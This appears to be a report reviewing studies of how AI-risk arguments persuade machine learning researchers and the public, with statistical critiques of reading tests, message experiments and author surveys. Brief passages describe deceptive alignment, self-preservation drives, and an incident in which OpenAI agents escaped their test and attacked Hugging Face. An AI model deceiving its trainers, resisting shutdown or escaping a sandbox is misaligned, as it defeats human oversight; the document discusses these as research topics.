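The story shows that speakers can underestimate their listeners. It is weaker evidence that frankness persuades anyone, because the official already held the view. In the comments on Soares's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader argued that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Another thought that always speaking frankly might be good advice for Soares because it suited his personality, but was obviously wrong as a general rule.

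Soares mostly talked to politicians, and Hobbhahn to machine learning researchers. A politician who hears that AI might kill everyone can ask what the government should do, while a researcher is more likely to ask how it would happen and whether the speaker can demonstrate it. Hobbhahn's later comment, written after he had started talking to lawmakers, is somewhat closer to Soares's view. They still seem to disagree about how to discuss uncertainty. Hobbhahn finds it more persuasive to say that experts are very unsure, whereas Soares thinks that dwelling on whether the risk is 25% or 90% gives an official nothing definite, when either figure would justify stopping.

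Not mentioning extinction has a drawback with researchers too. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that listeners may go on thinking AI safety is about something else. Hobbhahn often met academics who thought it meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. A researcher may leave a conversation that leaves out extinction keen to work on interpretability, without having heard why the speaker was worried.

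### What a conversation can reveal

Interviewers quickly find out when researchers don't share their vocabulary. Leo Gao asked 38 people at NeurIPS in 2024 what AGI stands for, and in *My hobby* (2026) he reports that only 63% could tell him. (It stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly what this report calls human-level AI.) A questionnaire that used the abbreviation without explaining it would have collected answers from the other 37% too, with no sign that they were guessing.

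A conversation can also show a person's views changing. One researcher Gates spoke with gave two answers half an hour apart, that advanced AI is impossible and that they expected it in 150 years. A form with one box to tick would have recorded only one of these. In conversation, Hobbhahn could also learn that someone's real obstacle was the need to publish, which people may not think to write on a form about AI risk.

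But researchers also react to the person they are talking to. Gao usually had a friend with him while he collected answers, and he noticed that people's enthusiasm varied a lot depending on which friend it was. His question took five seconds to answer, and an hour of argument about human extinction leaves much more room for such effects.

Organizers also tend to recommend what they are good at. Hobbhahn, a machine learning researcher, found that technical openings work, while Soares, who is certain of the danger, found that speaking with certainty works. A professor commenting on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics, mostly in psychology, biology and economics. He reported that it helped to match the topic to the listener's politics: bias and unemployment for the left, censorship and military misuse for libertarians,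 and extinction for conservatives. He also liked to begin with a science fiction film the other person loved, which is nearly the opposite of Hobbhahn's advice.

All of them may be right about their own conversations, but none compared two openings with similar listeners. An organizer could easily do this by tossing a coin before each conversation to choose the opening. Suppose that 60% of listeners take a technical opening seriously and 40% an extinction opening. With 50 conversations of each kind, luck alone would typically shift the gap by about 10 percentage points, so a true gap of 20 points would probably be visible. A gap of 10 points would need about 400 conversations in total to show up as clearly, somewhat more than Arkose held in a year and a half. Someone other than the speaker would have to judge the reactions, preferably without knowing how each conversation began.

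## Reading tests with machine learning researchers

Hobbhahn and Soares each recommended the opening that had worked for them, but they had talked to different people. In a reading test, every participant reads the same text, with no speaker whose manner could influence them. Vael Gates, who had interviewed the 97 researchers, ran one such test with Collin Burns in 2022, and Field published another in 2025.

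### Eight texts and 28 readers

Gates and Burns described theirs as a small pilot when they published *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* in December 2022. They picked authors at random from three of the main machine learning conferences of 2021 and asked them to go through eight essays, blog posts and recorded talks, which took about three and a half hours in all. Roughly 28 people rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it, and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gives this order:

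| Overall place | Author | Subject | Position in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Larger AI systems gain abilities nobody planned | 3rd |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | What the interviewed researchers thought of the risk arguments | 7th |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | Why researchers who work on language should engage with AI safety | 2nd |
| 4–5 | John Schulman | Common misconceptions about alignment | 8th |
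| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | Objectives that leave something out | 1st |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | An overview of research directions | 6th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce a misaligned system | 5th |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith | Why power-seeking AI could be an existential risk | 4th |

Steinhardt and Bowman are university machine learning researchers, and Schulman co-founded OpenAI. Cotra studied AI risk for a charitable funder.

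Steinhardt came first on all three questions, and Carlsmith came last or shared last place on all three. Differences between neighbouring places are much less reliable. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 on liking and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, so a different set of 28 readers could easily have reversed them. A commenter calculated that if researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap this large would turn up about 29% of the time.

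The same people rated both pieces, but the commenter's calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups. A generous reader raised both averages, so a calculation that allowed for this would be better at detecting a difference between the pieces. If the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.5, the 29% would fall to about 14%, which is still too high to conclude that researchers preferred either piece. Gates considered a formal test, couldn't work out how to handle three ratings per person per text, and published summary figures instead.

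Some people were surprised to see the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith at the bottom of the table. All three were popular among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI. Gates and Burns also admired them. They concluded that pieces that appeal to people already worried about AI may not persuade machine learning researchers.

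### What the readers complained about

In written answers, readers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

These complaints need different remedies. A text by an AI researcher would satisfy someone who only wants to hear from one, and an editor could cut some of the philosophy. But rewording a text doesn't add missing evidence, and a text that leaves out existential risk no longer makes the case for it. One commenter thought Gates and Burns had assumed that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. After a quick look at the written answers, the commenter had the impression that many of the researchers already knew the basic case and didn't believe it.

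### A high rating without a changed mind

Gates and Burns asked readers whether they agreed with each piece, but not whether it had changed their view of existential risk. For example, a researcher might give an agreement rating of 6 to a text saying that larger models will acquire unexpected abilities, because they already believed it. They might then give 3 to a text saying that AI could well cause a catastrophe this century, a claim they would have rated 2 the day before. Only the second text changed their view, though it got half the rating.

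Something like this may have happened with Steinhardt's series. Most of what participants read explained how a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind, and barely mentioned alignment. One of his examples is Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago. With 56 layers, the pile would have done nothing, but with 57 and nobody supervising, it would have killed everyone nearby.

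The last post that participants read, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, does discuss alignment, specifically deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only until its training ends. Steinhardt admits that he first found the idea "pretty crazy and implausible". On reflection, he decided that he had reacted this way because the systems of the day were bad at long-term planning, and he thought that larger ones might acquire that ability without anyone designing it.

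He then gives reasons why the story still probably won't come true as written. A system that wants what its trainers want would score just as well in training as one that is pretending, so engineers can't tell from a perfect score which one they have. Most agents, including humans, don't maximize any fixed reward. And complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong. He therefore expects something roughly similar but different in many details. He also suggests experiments, such as looking for cases where larger models behave worse than smaller ones in unfamiliar situations.

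A machine learning researcher would understandably enjoy this series, because Steinhardt starts from the reader's likely reaction, takes the objections seriously, and ends with work the reader knows how to do. But someone who rated their agreement with the series 7 may have agreed with the warning, the doubts about it, or the remarks about uranium. One commenter on the post considered even this careful version a "sci-fi scenario" and thought people gave such things too much attention.

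The two texts that argued most directly for existential risk, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, were the least popular. Readers may have disliked the writing or the conclusion. If it was the conclusion, any text that stated it would have the same problem.

### Author, topic and style

Steinhardt's and Carlsmith's pieces differ in too many ways to tell from the ratings which difference mattered. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who wrote mostly about neural networks, while Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote mostly about catastrophe. Readers could see the authors' names. They also all read Carlsmith's abstract premises directly after Steinhardt's examples, and nobody knows how Carlsmith's piece would have fared if it had come first.

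Tiredness can't explain much of the ranking, since Gates's talk came seventh in the order and tied for second place. Gates isn't an AI researcher, so readers weren't just favoring colleagues. But the talk may have benefited from being about AI researchers' opinions, and from participants knowing that Gates was running the survey. Gates doubted that they were being polite, because they criticized the pieces freely in their written answers.

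A future organizer could separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. Half the readers might see an essay under a philosopher's name and the other half the same essay under an engineer's, with the deception explained to them afterwards. Other readers could get two versions of one argument, one with a thought experiment and the other with a laboratory result. Each reader should get the texts in a random order, or only one of them.

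### Field's experiment

Field took the last of these options, which made his survey a proper experiment. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. The invitees also included about 100 doctoral students and some participants in the Cambridge AI safety research programme that was supporting him. The programme's participants account for most of the safety researchers in his sample.

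Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field had taken 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and reworded the nine most popular as statements. Here is how many people agreed with some of them before reading:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
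| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI (by Field's strict definition) is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

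The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people exaggerate the danger. These views are compatible, but the 77% therefore includes many people who wouldn't be described as worried.

Each participant then got one of four texts at random. The first was Russell's reply to Lanier, and the second was Joy's 2000 warning, which is mainly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control text was a *Wired* article on preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk.

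Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. It had ranked only in the middle in the pilot, but there it was compared with passages by Steinhardt and Bowman rather than with Joy, Aschenbrenner and a news article.

After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to say that people overstate the risks and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. Field couldn't distinguish these shifts from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Some written comments repeat the complaints from 2022. One participant saw no evidence in the text, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two others objected to forecasting AI by extending a trend, which is how Aschenbrenner argues. These two rejected the reasoning, so a calmer tone would not have won them over.

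### How large an effect would have shown

If the four texts shared the 87 people who got past the reading equally, about 22 people read each one.

Researchers usually want an experiment to have an 80% chance of catching a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. By those conventions, the smallest difference between two groups of n people that is likely to show up is about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations,

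where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. With n = 21.75, this comes to 0.85. On the statement that people overstate the risks, the standard deviation was 1.19 points, so Russell's readers would have had to end up a full point away from the control group. That is like the average reader going from "neutral" to "disagree" after five minutes with one passage.

The table shows what it would take to detect smaller effects. The last column assumes that 8% of the people invited finish the reading, as in Field's survey.

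| True effect, in standard deviations | In points on the five-point scale | Readers needed per text | Invitations needed for four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.0 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 63 | 3,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 174 | 8,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 392 | 19,600 |

Field could detect a somewhat smaller effect than the one in the first row, because he also had each person's earlier answers. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, comparing the changes would lower the detectable effect to about 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.6 points. That would still be a large effect for a short passage.

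He also compared three texts with the control on nine statements, which makes 27 comparisons. One or two of them would probably look significant by luck even if no text had any effect, so a single striking result would not have been strong evidence either.

Field suggests that the texts made little difference because people have robust worldviews and may defend them. That could well be true, but an experiment of this size would probably have missed a shift of a quarter of a point among readers of Russell's passage. The result counts against any very large effect from a short reading.

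### Tools and agents

Field distinguishes two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who think future AI will be a tool without goals also tend to think that we can switch it off and that its risks are overstated, and to want human-level AI sooner. The other group expects self-preservation drives to emerge and thinks researchers should worry.

Field's two worldviews fit the debate between LeCun and Russell rather well, but he derived them from correlations between answers, linking two beliefs whenever the correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, someone who agrees more than average with one statement also agrees more than average with the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the links are stronger, but many researchers must hold a mixture of the two views, so the data look more like a spectrum than two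 camps.

The link with preferred timelines can also be causal in either direction. A person who thinks AI is easy to switch off has less reason to delay it, and a person eager to build it may prefer to believe that it is easy to switch off.

### Does learning the terms make people worry?

Field found that the participants least familiar with terms from AI safety were also the least concerned. He took this as a sign that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and recommended that people who communicate about AI safety begin with its basic concepts.

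He overstates how little researchers knew when he writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea about subgoals. The 21% are those who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so some of them also recognized the name.

People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name. Of the same experts, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples, though many of them presumably do this every week. About half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, but far fewer knew the term for the argument that predicts them.

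The link between familiarity and concern is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field's chart also appears to mark correlations as small as −0.11 as statistically significant, but with 111 people, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

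Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Of the participants who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Such figures could arise in at least two ways even if learning the terms persuades nobody. People who are already worried may read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Or a few safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, may produce most of the pattern.

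The second possibility is easy to check roughly. Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, of whom eight were safety researchers. On the statement that people overstate the risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3. Suppose that safety researchers average 3 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.35 across the whole group. Even if familiarity made no difference to concern within either group, the correlation across all 86 people would be about −0.18, which is most of the −0.23. My guesses about familiarity could be wrong, but anyone with the raw data could settle this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

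To find out whether teaching people the concepts persuades them, an organizer would have to teach a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers. Russell's passage was a small step toward this, since it explains the main idea without jargon, but its effect was too small for Field to detect.

### Tests since Field's

Nobody seems to have published a later randomized test of risk arguments on machine learning researchers. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares argued that AI poses an extinction risk, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, raised objections. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, if companies continue largely unimpeded,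 rose from about 50% to about 70%.

Newcomers to the arguments moved most: nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge of the arguments as expert level, none raised it and two lowered it. This is weak evidence that experts resist the case. The ten were rating how much they had heard or read about AI risk, which doesn't make them machine learning researchers, and only eight of the 89 people were academic researchers in any subject. People who know the arguments well have also probably taken them into account already, so another hour of them shouldn't change their estimates much.

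Ten people is also a very small group. Even if one expert in five would raise their estimate after such an evening, there is about an 11% chance that nobody in a group of ten would.

The event had no comparison group. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number right after hearing him. Still, one result bears on Field's: before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't. If familiarity alone produced concern, they should have been more worried, though people who chose to attend this talk may have been worried for many other reasons.

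A larger experiment with AI researchers covers a different subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model has subjective experience. Some read a version without safeguards, some read a version with safeguards, and a control group read neither. On the question that followed, the control group averaged 0.52 and the group that read the version without safeguards averaged −0.60, on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

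That is a big difference, but it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, because the groups were judging different situations. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how many researchers organizers can recruit. Between 168 and 179 AI researchers answered in each group, about eight times as many as read each of Field's texts. Groups of that size would probably have been large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

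## Message tests with the general public

Nearly all the experiments large enough to detect a small effect of a risk message tested members of the public. They also measured different outcomes. A message can raise someone's estimate of the danger without making them more willing to act, and people sometimes support action without believing in the danger.

### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its list of ten arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. AI Impacts presumably assigned the texts at random. Each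 text was either one of the ten arguments or a control, introduced in the same way, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

People started out worried, with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. In the largest poll, 20% (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate after reading, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. If the texts had no effect and people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

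The arguments did not all do equally well:

| Effect on people's estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | People with much more power may choose futures that others would find catastrophic; AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies; events will move too fast for people to control |
| Raised them less | Humans will lose out to a smarter "species"; capable AI systems will have the wrong goals; people will hand over their decisions to more competent systems |
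| Near the bottom | Nobody understands how AI systems work; AI will have very large effects; AI will make competition fiercer; the control about music |
| Bottom | Experts think extinction is a real possibility |

About 45 people read each text. At the average rates, nine would go up and seven down, and chance alone would typically shift that gap of two by about four people. The order of the texts is therefore only weak evidence, though it fits the complaint that researchers find misuse by people more believable than machines acting on their own.

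The message about expert opinion came last because, as a reader of the post pointed out, it mentioned expert estimates of around 5%. Someone who had just answered 24% learned that the experts were less worried than they were, and lowered their estimate.

The music text was the third worst at raising estimates of extinction risk, but people rated it the third most compelling. They may have found it a good argument that AI will help to make music. Either way, the ratings did not show which texts changed people's minds about extinction.

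In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, such as that elephants don't dominate beetles. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it alone, often after saying that the argument was fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 times, so the arguments and counterarguments together probably lowered estimates. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. But it did not randomly decide who saw the counterarguments, so the difference between polls could have other causes. It also didn't include replies to the counterarguments, which a reader suggested adding next time.

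AI Impacts called its polls "small and scrappy" and did not say who paid for them. The result is unfavourable to AI Impacts' own side, since it suggests that a brief case for AI risk may not persuade people who also read a few lines of rebuttal.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

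Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets differed in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

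The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines:

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
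| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the first column and the +0.25 were clearly distinguishable from chance. The one sign of distraction, the −0.42, came close to that standard but disappeared when they repeated the question with more people. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

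The headlines raised people's ratings of what AI could do by an average of a quarter of a point, which is probably too small a shift for Field's reading test on experts to detect. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating may mean only that a person thinks AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, not that they expect one.

The finding answers only part of the critics' complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts it as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are often what concern the researchers who make the complaint. For example, a government could move grants from research on biased software to research on superintelligence even if no citizen became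 less worried about bias.

### Choosing between 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Two of the four co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and the other two work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The team accepts that extinction is a real danger but doubts that talking about it will mobilize anyone.

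In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about three times per person, or about 3,500 times in all.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues report that this theme was the weakest in every demographic group, but their own breakdown shows that 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Inequality also did poorly, as did mental health, largely because of one mental health message about a chatbot that had been "a good therapist" until it made its user doubt reality. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence could lower the result for a whole theme.

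The test of 18 messages only ranks them against each other. A person who finds all 18 alarming must still choose one of every four as the least compelling, and if they usually choose the one about extinction, it will come last even though it alarmed them. Participants did not estimate a risk before and after reading the messages, so the test cannot show whether any message changed a belief. Nobody signed a petition either. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

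Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more easily with things that affect their own lives. The first idea fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results. If readers avoided news about extinction, the headlines should not have raised their ratings of what AI could do.

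### Frames about bias

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the largest project after Hoes and Gilardi's, but it hardly concerns existential risk. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults. It randomly assigned each person to read either nothing or a short message for at least 30 seconds, then asked about bias in AI, support for regulation and common misconceptions. The MacArthur Foundation was a partner in the earlier phase of the research, according to the Social Science Research Council (2021).

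The effects were modest. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful agreed 6.5% more strongly than the control group that biased AI causes harm. For a version about society's biases that left out power, the difference was 1.75%. The institute also measured support for policies, but the results it charts to support its advice are all about understanding. It tested 32 messages in three experiments, each with at least five groups of questions. If it compared every message with the control on all of them, about eight of the 160 results would look significant by chance. The institute published the results in 2026, but the answers date from July 2022 to March 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

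In the FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups, some people argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they read that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something that people control. This finding did not come from a randomized comparison. The institute counts it as a success because it regards the existential threat as a misconception that crowds out talk of bias and social justice. Someone who thinks the threat is real would call the reassurance false.

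### Focus groups after the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious, an American opinion research firm, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their reactions moment by moment as they listened to a script. The study did not use random assignment, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not give the number of participants or name a client.

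The July script argued that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

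This is suggestive, but the August groups were different people, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script too. One change was to admit that the danger sounds like Hollywood, after which participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In July, people supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so their support is no evidence that the case for catastrophe had persuaded them.

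### Would researchers react in the same way?

Unlike these participants, machine learning researchers know how the systems work, depend on the field for their careers, and often already have a view on AI risk.

Researchers' prior views should make them harder to persuade than the public. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, the average risk estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the arguments before, but by only three among those who had heard a great deal. But researchers can be new to the arguments too, as many of Gates's interviewees were. The public results are probably a better guide to these researchers than to those who have followed LeCun's arguments with Russell for years, though there must be fewer newcomers now.

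Technical knowledge helps people think of counterarguments. Gates's interviewees came up with testing, better objectives and human monitoring on their own, so a researcher who reads a one-sided case for AI risk is in much the same position as the people in AI Impacts' first poll, who saw rebuttals printed below the arguments. This may be the most useful result of the public tests for anyone writing for researchers, though it comes from 40 people. It suggests that a text should raise the obvious objections and answer them, as Steinhardt's series did.

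Arguments about AI risk are harder to accept for people with a stake in the field. A member of the public can raise their estimate of the risk from 11% to 30% and carry on as before, whereas Bengio had to question the value of his life's work. So a test in which people move a slider a few points is weak evidence of what would persuade a researcher to change topic.

Some of the findings should still carry over to researchers, including the small size of the effects. If five headlines move people with no particular stake by a quarter of a point, a short passage is unlikely to do much more to people who have already made up their minds, unless it answers their main objection. A longer exposure might do more. Hou and colleagues shifted opinions in a single session with three articles on the dangers of AI.

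Machine learning researchers, like the general public, can probably find a text compelling without changing their minds, which is another reason to be careful with the ratings in Gates and Burns's pilot.

Researchers probably share some of the public's preference for a real case over a prediction. Those in the reading tests asked for empirical evidence, and some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see the problem in current systems first. But the Engagious participants were hearing about the Hugging Face attack for the first time, in a version written to be easy to follow. A researcher will know that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, and may conclude, like LeCun, that the lesson is to build better sandboxes. For researchers, the incident would have to come with METR's technical account, and they would still argue about what it shows.

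Other findings probably don't transfer:

- **Jobs and children.** These themes won a contest over what would make an ordinary voter act. A researcher who becomes concerned about unemployment has not moved on existential risk at all. The explanation may still apply, because people engage with what touches their own lives. For a researcher that could be a strange result in their own experiment, or, as Hobbhahn found, the need to publish.
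- **Expert opinion.** A figure of 5% pulled down members of the public who had started at 24%. It might pull up a researcher who had started at 1%. Researchers can also judge the experts' reasons for themselves, and may know some of the experts.
- **Warnings from executives.** Conservatives' distrust of Musk, Altman and Amodei says little about how a researcher would react to Hinton, whom they are likely to know as a scientist.
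- **Reassurance about consciousness.** Many researchers already think that AI isn't conscious, and Russell's version of the argument doesn't need it to be. Someone who knows that version has no reason to relax on hearing it.

One researcher who answered Field's survey sounded like the public, writing that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". So many researchers may share the public's greater concern for present harms, even if they have different harms in mind.

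Nobody has yet tested the same risk message on both AI researchers and the public. This would not be hard to do, since *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave both groups the same randomized question on a different subject. A test of risk messages could use that design, randomly add counterarguments and replies to half of the texts, and ask for an estimate of the risk before and after reading. If researchers already have the objections in mind, including the counterarguments should lower the public's estimates much more than researchers'.

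## Large surveys of AI authors

AI Impacts, which tested its ten arguments on the public, has also run much larger surveys of AI researchers. Its leader, Katja Grace, has asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions four times since 2016.

| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 | 17% |
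| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers predate the Hugging Face break-in and the recent figures on automated AI research. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

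### Russell's argument as a survey question

AI Impacts shows some respondents an excerpt from Russell's 2014 reply to Lanier, from which Field later took a passage for his reading test. It then asks them whether the argument points at an important problem, how hard that problem is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on it today. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first answers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) the 2023 answers.

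| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 49% | 57% |

The 19-point rise in the first row between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance. Even if only 100 people had answered in 2016 and 200 in 2022, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 600 times.

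But different people answered each time, so the rise doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. If nobody who was publishing in 2016 changed their mind, and half of the authors in 2022 were newcomers, then 77% of the newcomers would have had to call the problem very important. That seems too high for turnover to explain the whole rise, though it could explain part of it.

In those six years, Clark and Amodei also published their account of the burning boat, Russell published his book, and language models improved enormously. Respondents knew the argument was Russell's, and none saw a different argument for comparison, so the effect of his reasoning can't be separated from the effect of his reputation.

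Many researchers thought the problem was important but didn't think working on it was the best use of their time. In 2016, 63% said working on it was less valuable than working on other AI problems, and 8% said it was more valuable. By 2022, these figures were 40% and 27%. Hobbhahn met the same attitude among academics who agreed with him but continued their own research.

### The intelligence explosion

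Another question gives a short version of Good's argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and, within five years, speed up technological progress more than tenfold. Respondents say how likely this argument is to be broadly correct.

In 2016, 12% of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% said likely and 21% said about even, so half gave it at least an even chance. The median answer in 2022 was "about even", and in 2023, 53% gave it at least an even chance. Opinion hardly changed over those seven years, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the last one.

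But the question is conditional, so a researcher who moves their forecast for AI automating research from 2070 to 2035 has no reason to change their view of what would follow.

### The chance of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its main question on extinction. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with different causes or dates:

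| Version | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person couldn't give a higher probability for the second version than for the first. Different people answered each version, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. But the result fits a well-known finding in psychology that a specific story can seem more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming loss of control may have helped people imagine a catastrophe.

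In 2024 the median answer to the first version doubled from 5% to 10%. This may reflect only a small shift in opinion. People like round numbers and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents saying 10% or more passes half. Across the 2023 questions, a third to a half of respondents gave at least 10%, according to AI Impacts. Portfolio reports that 51% did in 2024, for the three versions combined.

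The average rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the 2023 answers had a standard deviation of 23 points. If the spread was similar in 2024 and about half the respondents again got the first version, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Opinion probably shifted slightly.

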